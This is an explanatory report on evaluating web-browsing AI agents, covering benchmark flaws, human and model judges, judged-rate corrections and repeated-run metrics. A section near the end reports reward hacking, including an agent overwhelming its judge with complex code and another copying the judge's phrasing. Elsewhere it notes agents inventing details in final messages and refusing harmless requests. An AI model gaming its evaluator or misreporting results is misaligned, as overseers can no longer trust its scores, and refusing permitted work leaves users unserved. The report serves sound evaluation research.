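Besides the ambiguous instructions and outdated dates, they found that WebVoyager gives the agent a starting page but does not require it to stay on that site. An agent that can't find a vegetarian lasagna recipe on one site may look on another. About 15% of the tasks ask for facts that a language model may already know or could find with a single search, such as the world record for the 100-meter sprint. Some tasks depend on the time of day, like finding a locksmith who is open now. Others depend on the agent's location. The sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its home page in some countries, and European visitors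 often have to dismiss a cookie notice.

The repaired version, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks: 45 for search engines and 35 for each of 14 other sites. Each task names the site the agent must use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. The tester may repeat a run only after a fault outside the agent, such as an outage or a CAPTCHA. Two researchers review every run against the task's written criteria, which list acceptable answers and required interactions.

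The reviewers agreed on 95.9% of their verdicts. If each had passed 68.6% of the runs at random, they would have agreed on about 57%. Given that chance rate, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, would be about 0.90. Even if every disputed verdict went the same way, the success rate would change by only about 4 percentage points.

Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. The two tests differed in many ways at once:

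| What differed | OpenAI's test | Akkil and colleagues' test | Likely effect on the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | WebVoyager without an undisclosed number of tasks | Easy lookups replaced by harder tasks | Lower |
| Website | Original tasks did not require a particular site | Agent must use the named site | Lower |
| Judging | Not disclosed | Two people with written criteria | Probably lower |
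| CAPTCHAs | Not disclosed | A person may step in on a site the task needs | Higher, if anything |
| Retries | Not disclosed | Only after outside faults | Unclear |
| Location and dates | Not disclosed | US address recommended; dates set relative to the test day | Unclear |
| Time of test | Earlier | Later, after changes to the sites and perhaps to Operator | Unclear |

Rough limits are possible for two of these causes. If 15% of the tasks were replaced and Operator's success on that share fell from 100% to 50%, its overall rate would fall by 7.5 points. If OpenAI removed 55 tasks, as Browser Use's developers did, and Operator would have failed all of them, its 87% on the remaining tasks would be about 80% on the full set. Together these effects come close to the 18.4-point gap, but both assumptions are guesses. Finding the real causes would require running the same agent several times and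 changing one rule each time, which Akkil and colleagues did not do.

The gap therefore shows that OpenAI's figure is not a safe forecast under stricter rules, but not that the figure was false. All five authors also list an affiliation with Emergence AI, which makes a competitor to Operator called Agent-E and so benefits from a low score for Operator. But the written criteria and the recordings of each run make the result easier to check than OpenAI's.

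The variation between sites matters more for a forecast than the average. Operator completed all its tasks on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com rate has a 95% margin of about ±16 points, and the true rate on Apple's site could be as low as about 91%, but the two ranges are still far apart. A hotel-booking company that planned around the 68.6% average would expect 314 failures per 1,000 requests, but the Booking.com result suggests about 650.

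### The same agents on three live test sets

In most of these comparisons, each developer ran its own test. Awadallah and colleagues instead ran several agents on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, a third live test that Microsoft wrote to cover less common kinds of task. Automatic judges, not people, scored all the runs, but the results show how much the choice of live tasks can matter.

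Two of the agents use a set-of-marks program, which gives a general model a screenshot with a label on each clickable element. The table leaves out scores that Awadallah and colleagues copied from other developers.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench, final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-5.4 agent | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5, set-of-marks | 90.6% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
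| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| o3, set-of-marks | 79.3% | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |

No agent has one live success rate. GPT-5's score falls by 45 points between WebVoyager and WebTailBench, and that of Fara1.5-27B falls by 49.

The order of GPT-5 and Fara1.5-27B changes twice across three benchmarks. GPT-5 leads by 1.3 points on WebVoyager, a difference that could easily be chance. Fara1.5-27B leads by 14.6 points on Online-Mind2Web, which is too large a difference to be chance. GPT-5 leads again on WebTailBench, but Fara1.5-27B is ahead on that benchmark's separate score for taking the right intermediate steps, by 72.9% to 69.2%. A buyer who looked only at WebTailBench could therefore favor either agent, depending on which score they used.

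The rankings agree better across all seven agents than this pair suggests. The rank correlation is 0.89 between WebVoyager and each of the other two tests, and 0.75 between Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench. But four of the seven agents belong to Microsoft's Fara family, and three of those learned from the GPT-5.4 agent, so the correlations are probably higher than for seven unrelated agents.

The columns differ in their judges as well as their tasks. WebVoyager uses GPT-4o, Online-Mind2Web uses a program built on o4-mini, and WebTailBench uses a multi-stage judge with GPT-5.2 and o4-mini. When an agent's score falls from one column to the next, the tasks may be harder, the judge may be stricter, or both. To separate the two effects, people would have to judge a sample of runs from all three tests by the same criteria.

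The software around the model can matter as much as the choice of model. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 57.7% in Microsoft's set-of-marks program but 42.3% in the older SeeAct program, according to *SeeAct*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the same benchmark differ even more. *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), Le Fil IA's news summary of a model release by the research institute Ai2, reports 65.8%, while Steel.dev lists 90.5% for the model in a program called Agent Browser Protocol. Different judging could account for part of that gap. A company should therefore test the complete product it plans to deploy, because a published score for the underlying model may come from different software.

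The most recent agents also rank differently on different benchmarks. According to Le Fil IA, the largest MolmoWeb 2 model outscored GLM-5.3-Flash on Online-Mind2Web, 75.3% to 70.7%, but trailed it on WebVoyager, 94.2% to 95.4%. The WebVoyager difference is too small to mean much. When agents score around 95%, the remaining failures may come as much from judging errors and outdated tasks as from lack of skill.

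### Sites that keep agents out

Live tests use real websites, but not a representative sample. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection. In ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues kept many defended sites but dropped region-restricted sites and tasks that require a government identity check or a code sent to a phone. These choices make a test practical, but they remove the sites where a customer's request is most likely to fail.

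Testers also repeat runs that a site has blocked. Awadallah and colleagues first run each task through Browserbase, a browser-hosting service that reduces blocking, then rerun the blocked tasks without it. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of getting in, at least one of two attempts would get in 96% of the time. A customer whose agent tries only once would be blocked 20% of the time, five times as often as the test suggests. Repeating blocked runs is reasonable when the aim is to measure skill, but the tester should also report how many first attempts were blocked.

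How often sites will block agents is hard to predict because detection methods are changing. *FP-Agent* built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded seven agents using it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use, with about 1,000 runs each. It also recorded 56 students doing the same tasks on their own computers, then trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart.

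Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents share them. Behavior was much more useful, since some agents paste text instead of typing it, jump straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scroll in sudden leaps. The classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection from Cloudflare, which protects many websites, detected only one.

If sites adopt behavioral detection, an agent's admission rate could therefore fall sharply with no change in its skill, and a live score from before the change would be too high. It is uncertain how many sites will adopt the method. All the people in the study were students at one university, so a site would first need to know how often the method mistakes other customers, such as those who use a password manager or assistive software, for agents.

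Changes that make an agent more skillful may also make it easier to detect. Navigator n1.5 can fill in several form fields at once by running a script on the page, which Yutori says makes it faster and more accurate. Filling in forms without keystrokes is one of the behaviors that helped the FP-Agent classifier identify agents. The FP-Agent study didn't include Navigator, so it is unknown whether sites would block it for this reason. A test on sites without strong bot protection would show the gain in accuracy but miss any failures caused by blocking.

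### Stopping before the purchase

Live tests usually end before payment, so each one needs a rule for scoring an agent that stops there. In Awadallah and colleagues' tests, Fara1.5 may ask the user for permission before an irreversible step. Since there is no user, the software sends a standard reply telling the agent to continue without taking such a step or inventing information. WebTailBench counts a proper stop as a success if the agent could not legitimately go further with the information it had.

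ClawBench treats stopping differently. It gives the agent the user's details, and the run fails if the agent never attempts the final request. An agent that fills in a passenger form correctly and then waits at the payment page could therefore fail ClawBench but pass the other test. The better rule for a forecast depends on whether the product asks the customer to confirm each purchase.

ClawBench consists of 153 tasks that would change data on a site, such as orders, bookings and job applications, and its scores are much lower than those on the other live tests. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%. GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%, although the Microsoft agent built on it scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web. The two tests used different software and judges, and ClawBench counts most blocked runs as failures. Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes refused harmless requests.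 The 6.5% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can't operate web pages, but a company can't assume that an agent that scores well on finding information will also do well at placing orders.

In WebBench, a 2025 benchmark by the companies Halluminate and Skyvern, agents did markedly worse on tasks that change data, such as filling in a form, than on tasks that only read it. Skyvern sells a web agent and Halluminate tests agents for developers, so both benefit from showing that such tasks are hard. ClawBench, mostly by university researchers, supports the same conclusion, but only when its scores are compared with those on other benchmarks.

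Even ClawBench can't test what happens after the final request, because it blocks that request. It therefore misses failures such as the bank declining the card or someone else taking the last seat. A company can measure this step separately by having its agent make a small number of real, refundable purchases under supervision. If 5% of otherwise correct bookings failed at that point, a live success rate of 60% would fall to 57%.

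### Annotators and users

An annotator decides whether a run satisfied the written task, which may not mention everything the customer would consider in deciding whether the result was useful. For example, an agent that books the cheapest flight as instructed has succeeded by the annotator's standard, even if the customer would have paid $10 more to avoid a five-hour layover.

Annotators and customers may also look at different evidence. Online-Mind2Web's annotators worked from the actions and screenshots, not the agent's closing message. Xue and colleagues found that such messages often contain invented information, which can mislead a judge. But the message may be all that a customer reads. If the agent opens the right page, which shows a fare of $180, but reports $210, an annotator who looks only at the screenshots may pass the run even though the customer gets a wrong answer. Akkil and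 colleagues save the agent's final answer with the recording, so their reviewers can catch such errors.

Real requests are often less complete than test tasks. A customer may write "book me a flight" and expect the agent to ask where and when. Testers usually include all the necessary details, because nobody is available to answer questions during the run. This makes the test easier because the agent doesn't have to notice what is missing, but the agent also can't ask for help when it is unsure, which makes the test harder.

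Annotators also give a correct answer full credit no matter how long it took, even though a customer might have given up before it arrived. Operator's runs on Emergence WebVoyager took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes, and failed runs generally took longer than successful ones. A company should therefore set a realistic time limit before the test and count any later answer as a failure.

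## How automatic judges change the success rate

Developers can afford to pay people to check 300 runs for a final result, but not for every new version of an agent, so they leave most verdicts to software. Either a program applies fixed rules to the final state and the agent's answer, or a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. Both methods make mistakes, which can change an agent's measured success rate by more than many of the improvements developers report.

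### Rules that check the final state

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared the official rules of five web benchmarks with expert reviews of 1,302 trajectories from four agents. The rules recognized only 55.9% of the trajectories that the experts considered successful. For example, one WebArena task asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

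How much a rule undercounts successes depends on what it checks. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 16 were successes and 7 more had impossible tasks. On WebArena, 5 of the 23 runs marked as failures were successes. On WorkArena, where the rules check records in a business database, they found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%.

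Undercounting can also distort comparisons. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, an agent using GPT-5.5 and a memory aid passed 49 of 165 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25. After people reviewed the failures, the totals rose to 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm from the extra steps came from the scoring rules.

These reviewers looked only at runs scored as failures, but scoring rules also pass incorrect answers. In 176 WebArena tasks, an answer passes if it includes certain words, whatever else it contains. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, replaced this scoring with several model judges and corrected 71 tasks that its developers considered faulty, so its WebArena score is not directly comparable with one from the original rules.

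### WebJudge's three steps

Xue and colleagues built a model judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the key requirements of the task. For a flight, these might be the route, the dates and the maximum price.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
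3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

The second step addresses weaknesses in two older judges. Autonomous Evaluation uses only the last screenshot, so it can miss a filter that the agent set earlier. WebVoyager's judge uses every screenshot, and a run with over a hundred can have more than a model handles well. It also relies on the agent's final message, which can mislead it.

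With o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. On the same runs, Autonomous Evaluation agreed on 79.5%, and WebVoyager's judge, which could not score one of the agents, agreed on 78.7%. WebJudge's rate is fairly close to the rate at which people agree with each other, which was 89.3% in a check by Lù and colleagues and 88.4% in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026).

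WebJudge's success rates differed from human judges' by an average of 3.8 percentage points when it used o4-mini and 7.8 when it used GPT-4o. It scored all six agents lower than people did with o4-mini and higher with GPT-4o. For the same runs of OpenAI's Operator, which people scored at 61.3%, it gave 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o.

The version of WebJudge that does better on one benchmark can do worse on another. When Xue and colleagues applied WebJudge to the AgentRewardBench trajectories, the average gap was 10.5 points with o4-mini and 5.9 with GPT-4o. The o4-mini version was so strict on these trajectories that it rejected many real successes.

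### Model judges compared with experts and users

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges. None had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Judges often accepted the agent's own account. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

The table shows how this affects success rates on WebArena. The model judge is GPT-4o, reading the final page as an accessibility tree.

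| Agent | Experts | Rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules underestimate every agent's success rate, and the model judge overestimates it. Both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL 9 points lower. All three methods scored the same runs, so the reversal comes entirely from the judging. Two automatic methods can therefore agree on a wrong ranking.

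Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of success. Microsoft researchers who developed a newer judge reexamined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had marked as successful. The researchers considered 8 of them failures under their own guidelines.

*BrowserArena* instead measured how often a model chose the same agent as the user who set the task. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o matched the user's choice (one agent, the other or a tie) 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. The majority choice of new human annotators matched the user only 63.2% of the time. When ties were left out, the annotators matched the user every time, so they mostly disagreed about when a difference was too small to matter. With 25 tasks, each model's figure has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the study doesn't show that either model is worse than a second person. Preferences also don't give a success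 rate, because the better of two runs may still be a failure.

### The errors that agreement hides

An agreement rate combines two kinds of error, failing successful runs and passing failed ones. A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. We can calculate both from WebJudge's published results. The number of disagreements is the total number of errors, and the difference between the human and judged success rates shows how many more errors were of one kind than the other.

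| Agent | Success, people | Success, WebJudge (o4-mini) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 75% | 90% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 74% | 91% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 76% | 95% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 69% | 94% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 76% | 90% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 84% | 83% |

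WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts most often on Browser Use, but its estimate of that agent's success rate was 4 percentage points too low. Its verdicts matched less often on SeeAct, but its estimate was within 1 point because its errors nearly canceled out. Of its 44 wrong verdicts on SeeAct's 300 runs, 23 marked successes as failures and 21 marked failures as successes.

Agreement can also be high simply because most runs fail. A judge that marked every Agent-E run as a failure would agree with people 72% of the time but report a success rate of zero.

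### Correcting a judged success rate

If you know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, you can work back from the judged success rate q to the true rate p. The judge passes a share of the successes equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the failures equal to 1 − specificity. Therefore

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with p gives

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

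and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, since otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

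If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 60% of a booking agent's runs, the agent's true success rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%. With the same judge, an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time would have a pass rate of 41%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would have a pass rate of 76%. The judge overstates the success rates of weak agents because they produce many failures that it can wrongly pass, and understates those of strong agents because they produce many successes that it can wrongly fail. The 50-point difference between these two agents shrinks to 35 points, but their order stays the same.

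A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. When an agent's true success rate is 30%, only 66% of the runs that this judge passes are real successes. When the true rate is 80%, 95% are. The precision figures below 70% that Lù and colleagues report therefore partly reflect how often the agents of early 2025 failed, and don't mean that 30% of a better agent's passes would be wrong.

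The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 300 test runs, a judged rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5.5 points. If the tester measured the judge's error rates on 100 known successes and 100 known failures, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about ±10 points for the corrected rate of 57%. Much of the increase comes from dividing by 0.70, which magnifies the uncertainty in q.

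### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*) designed the newer Microsoft judge, the Universal Verifier, to mark fewer failed runs as successes. It writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and also checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in the cart.

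The verifier scores how well the agent worked and separately judges whether the user got the result. An agent that does everything right until a login wall stops it can get a full score for its work but still fail on the outcome. Awadallah and colleagues used the first score to choose live-site training runs for Fara1.5, accepting those that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Rosset and colleagues compared three automatic judges' verdicts with human verdicts on the outcomes of two sets of runs by Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs from WebTailBench, and outside annotators labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web.

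| Judge | WebTailBench: failures passed | WebTailBench: successes failed | Online-Mind2Web: failures passed | Online-Mind2Web: successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The 8% is a fairer estimate than the 1%, because the verifier's designer had refined the verifier using the 140 WebTailBench runs. Even so, it passed far fewer failed runs than the other two. It also rejected almost a third of the successful ones, so its scores need correcting too. At its Online-Mind2Web error rates, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score about 45%.

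Replacing the judge can change the apparent difference between agents. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge put GPT-5's success rate at 90.6% and Fara-7B's at 74.6%, a lead of 16 points. The Universal Verifier put them at 71.0% and 37.9%, a lead of 33 points. The smaller lead under the benchmark's judge matches the compression that the formula predicts when a judge passes many failures.

Changing only the model inside a judge can shift the measured success rate as much. When Rosset and colleagues switched WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, it passed 10% of the failed WebTailBench runs instead of 45%, but it failed 44% of the successful ones instead of 24%. For an agent with a true success rate of 60%, the judged rate would drop from 64% to 38%. A developer who upgraded the judge between two versions of an agent could easily conclude that the new version was worse.

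### When error rates do not carry over

The correction works only if the sensitivity and specificity it uses hold for the runs being scored. Suppose a tester measured WebJudge's error rates on Claude 3.7's runs and used them to correct Operator's score. The correction would raise WebJudge's 58.3% to 72.9%, but people judged 61.3% of the runs successful. The score would go from 3 points too low to almost 12 points too high.

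Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. Let s and t be the sensitivity and specificity that the tester measured, and s′ and t′ the values for the new agent. The corrected rate is then wrong by

[p × (s′ − s) + (1 − p) × (t − t′)] / (s + t − 1)

WebJudge passed a higher share of Operator's successes than of Claude's, and also a higher share of Operator's failures. Both terms are therefore positive, so the errors add together instead of canceling.

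Run length may explain some of these differences. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the AgentRewardBench data in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may differ in other ways too. But judges could miss more real successes from an agent that explores a site thoroughly than from one that goes straight to the goal.

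For weak judges, the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is small, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with biology exam questions, where the denominator for one judge was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look clearly worse.

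The correction can fail even when the error rates come from the same agent and benchmark. WebJudge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 32.2% on the full Online-Mind2Web benchmark. In the 106 runs in the table above, WebJudge passed 40% of that agent's failures. At that rate, an agent that never succeeded would score 40%, so the formula gives an impossible true rate of −16%. The 106 runs were probably not typical of the full benchmark, since their error rates imply that WebJudge passed nearly half of them.

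Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more likely. If a judge has a 70% chance of passing a particular failed run, the majority of three independent verdicts will pass it 78% of the time. Ameur and colleagues instead recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs.

### Agents trained against the judge

An agent's developer may also use the judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. Every failed run that the judge passes then earns a reward, so the agent may learn to produce more such runs. This lowers the judge's specificity for that agent, even though the judge has not changed.

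The judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, would give an agent with a true success rate of 50% a judged rate of 55%. If training only makes the agent's failures more convincing, and the specificity falls to 0.50, the judged rate rises to 70%. Correcting this with the old specificity would give 71%, so the developer would see a gain of 21 points even though the true rate had not changed.

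In *Gaia2*, an agent exploited its judge by overwhelming it with complex code. The developers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the agent's actions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent that looks for software defects got a higher score from its judge after adopting the judge's phrasing, although its precision had not improved.

Training with a judge doesn't always go wrong this way. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and websites, trained with GPT-4o as the judge for its web-browsing tasks. Its developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. They suggest that success is easier to define for a computer task than for general writing. An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk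 and Kosovan (2026) corrected the reward for the judge's errors, and their agents' success rates were on average 5.1 points higher than with the raw verdicts.

To forecast an agent's success rate, a developer should score the trained agent with a judge that had no part in its training, and measure that judge's error rates on runs from after the training. Awadallah and colleagues partly did the first. They used the Universal Verifier to select Fara1.5's live-site training runs and WebJudge to score the finished agent on Online-Mind2Web, but they had also used WebJudge to measure the agent that produced those training runs.

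## Repeated runs of the same task

Even a correct verdict describes only one run. Given the same instruction on the same site, a booking agent may pick the right flight in one run and the wrong date in the next. Runs can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random and because pages load at different speeds. Running each task several times shows how much of an agent's success comes from tasks it always completes and how much from tasks it completes only sometimes.

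### Success at least once and success every time

Testers summarize repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for models that write programs, where a tester can run k programs and keep one that works. pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, in which a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a company's records by calling functions. The agent never operates a web page, but pass^k works equally well for web agents. When k is 1, both measures equal the mean success rate.

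Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give the usual estimators. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, then for that task

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages the estimates over tasks.

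If the booking agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.222. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would instead give 0.8⁵, or 0.328.

Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power overestimates pass^5 on average. If a task's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^5 is 0.328. Some sets of ten runs will contain seven successes and others nine or ten, and the lucky sets raise the fifth power more than the unlucky ones lower it. Over many sets, this shortcut averages 0.406, while the formula with combinations averages 0.328. A single estimate from ten runs can still be far off, so the formula is only useful when averaged over many tasks.

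The formula can't estimate pass^20 from ten runs, and it gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Li and colleagues used the shortcut for most of their published pass^20 figures because scores of zero on every hard task would not distinguish the weaker models from one another.

### What an average hides

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of completing any task on each run, while agent B always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest. Both have a mean success rate of 80%.

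| | Mean success rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Agent B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general result that explains the difference. Suppose runs share some condition, such as the difficulty of the task or a fault on the site, and the chance of success p depends on it. The runs are otherwise independent. Then

pass^k = average of pᵏ ≥ (average of p)ᵏ

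pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − average of p)ᵏ

For k of 2 or more, the two sides are equal only if p is the same under every condition. With two runs, for example, pass^2 is the average of p², which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. For agent A, p is always 0.8, so the variance is zero and pass^2 is 0.8², or 64%. For agent B, p is 1 on 80% of tasks and 0 on the others, so the variance is 0.16 and pass^2 is 64% + 16% = 80%.

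The paper suggests checking for such shared conditions by looking at the gap between the measured pass^k and the k-th power of the mean rate. At k = 5, this gap is zero for agent A and 47 points for agent B.

Customers would also have very different experiences with the two agents. A customer who gives agent A the same job five days in a row has a 67% chance of at least one failure and can't predict when it will happen. With agent B, one customer in five finds out on the first day that the agent can't do the job, and can do it by hand from then on.

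### Repeated runs on live websites

*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) repeated tasks on live websites. Its 200 tasks on 28 sites involve security and privacy settings, and include refusing cookies, hiding a profile and signing out old sessions. The agent had accounts on the sites that need them, and a panel of three language models judged the runs.

Repeating a task that changes a website's state requires a reset. If the agent turns off marketing emails in one run, they stay off, and the next run starts with the task already done. The researchers therefore built a browser extension that records a person's clicks and replays them to restore the starting state before each run.

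They ran each model once on all 200 tasks. They then took every task the model had failed, plus two successes per site where available, and ran these two more times. The table gives results on these selected tasks for five of the eight models.

| Model | Selected tasks | Mean success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 71% | 90% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 | 46% | 70% | 23% |
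| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 | 46% | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 157 | 33% | 55% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 188 | 12% | 27% | 2% |

These figures are too low for the full benchmark because the selection includes every first-run failure but only some of the successes. A rough correction is possible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 122 of the 200 tasks in its first run and failed 78. Its 129 selected tasks therefore included about 51 first-run successes. A pass^3 of 22% means that it completed about 28 of those 51 tasks in all three runs. If it would also have completed the same share (55%) of all 122 first-run successes in two more runs, its pass^3 on the full set would be about 34%. It failed about 39 tasks all three times, so its pass@3 on the full set would be about 80%. The pass^3 estimate is less certain because the researchers sampled two successes per site regardless of how many there were.

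The same numbers show how much one run depends on luck. Sonnet failed 78 tasks the first time, but completed about half of them in at least one of the next two runs. A developer who studied only the first set of failures might spend time looking for missing skills when the agent has those skills but doesn't use them consistently.

Judging errors also matter more when runs are repeated. On 200 runs with human labels, the panel passed 94.8% of the successful runs and wrongly passed 3.5% of the failed ones. If its errors are independent, an agent that succeeds in all three runs of a task would get three passes only 85% of the time (0.948³), and an agent that fails all three would get at least one pass about 10% of the time. A small error rate can therefore make pass^k noticeably too low and pass@k too high. If the panel makes the same mistake every time it judges a task, extra runs don't make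 the problem worse.

### Repeated runs on whole desktops

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of inconsistent results in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Their tasks come from OSWorld, which is only partly a web test because it covers the whole desktop, including office programs and system settings.

Agent S3, using GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks and in all ten on about 36%, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42%. In a separate set of three runs, the same agent and model had a mean success rate of 57.6%. If every task had that success rate, pass^10 would be 0.4% rather than 36%, so this agent is much closer to agent B than to agent A.

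The researchers then changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times. They first tried deterministic decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next word, on three small open models. On larger models, they tested cosmetic changes to the desktop and instructions rewritten to state more clearly what counts as success.

| Change | Model | Mean success rate | pass^3 |
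|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| Deterministic decoding | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| Deterministic decoding | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
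| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Deterministic decoding helped two models and hurt the third. Even with it, pass^3 was 8 to 13 points below the mean rate. If random word choice were the only cause of inconsistency, all three runs of a task would have ended the same way and the two figures would have been equal. Small differences in the environment, such as when a window appears, probably account for much of the gap. A developer can't make an agent reliable just by turning off the randomness in the model.

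The cosmetic changes had a clear effect only on Claude, whose pass^3 fell by 5.5 points. This suggests that ten runs on an unchanging page may overstate how consistently a web agent would work on a page that varies slightly between visits.

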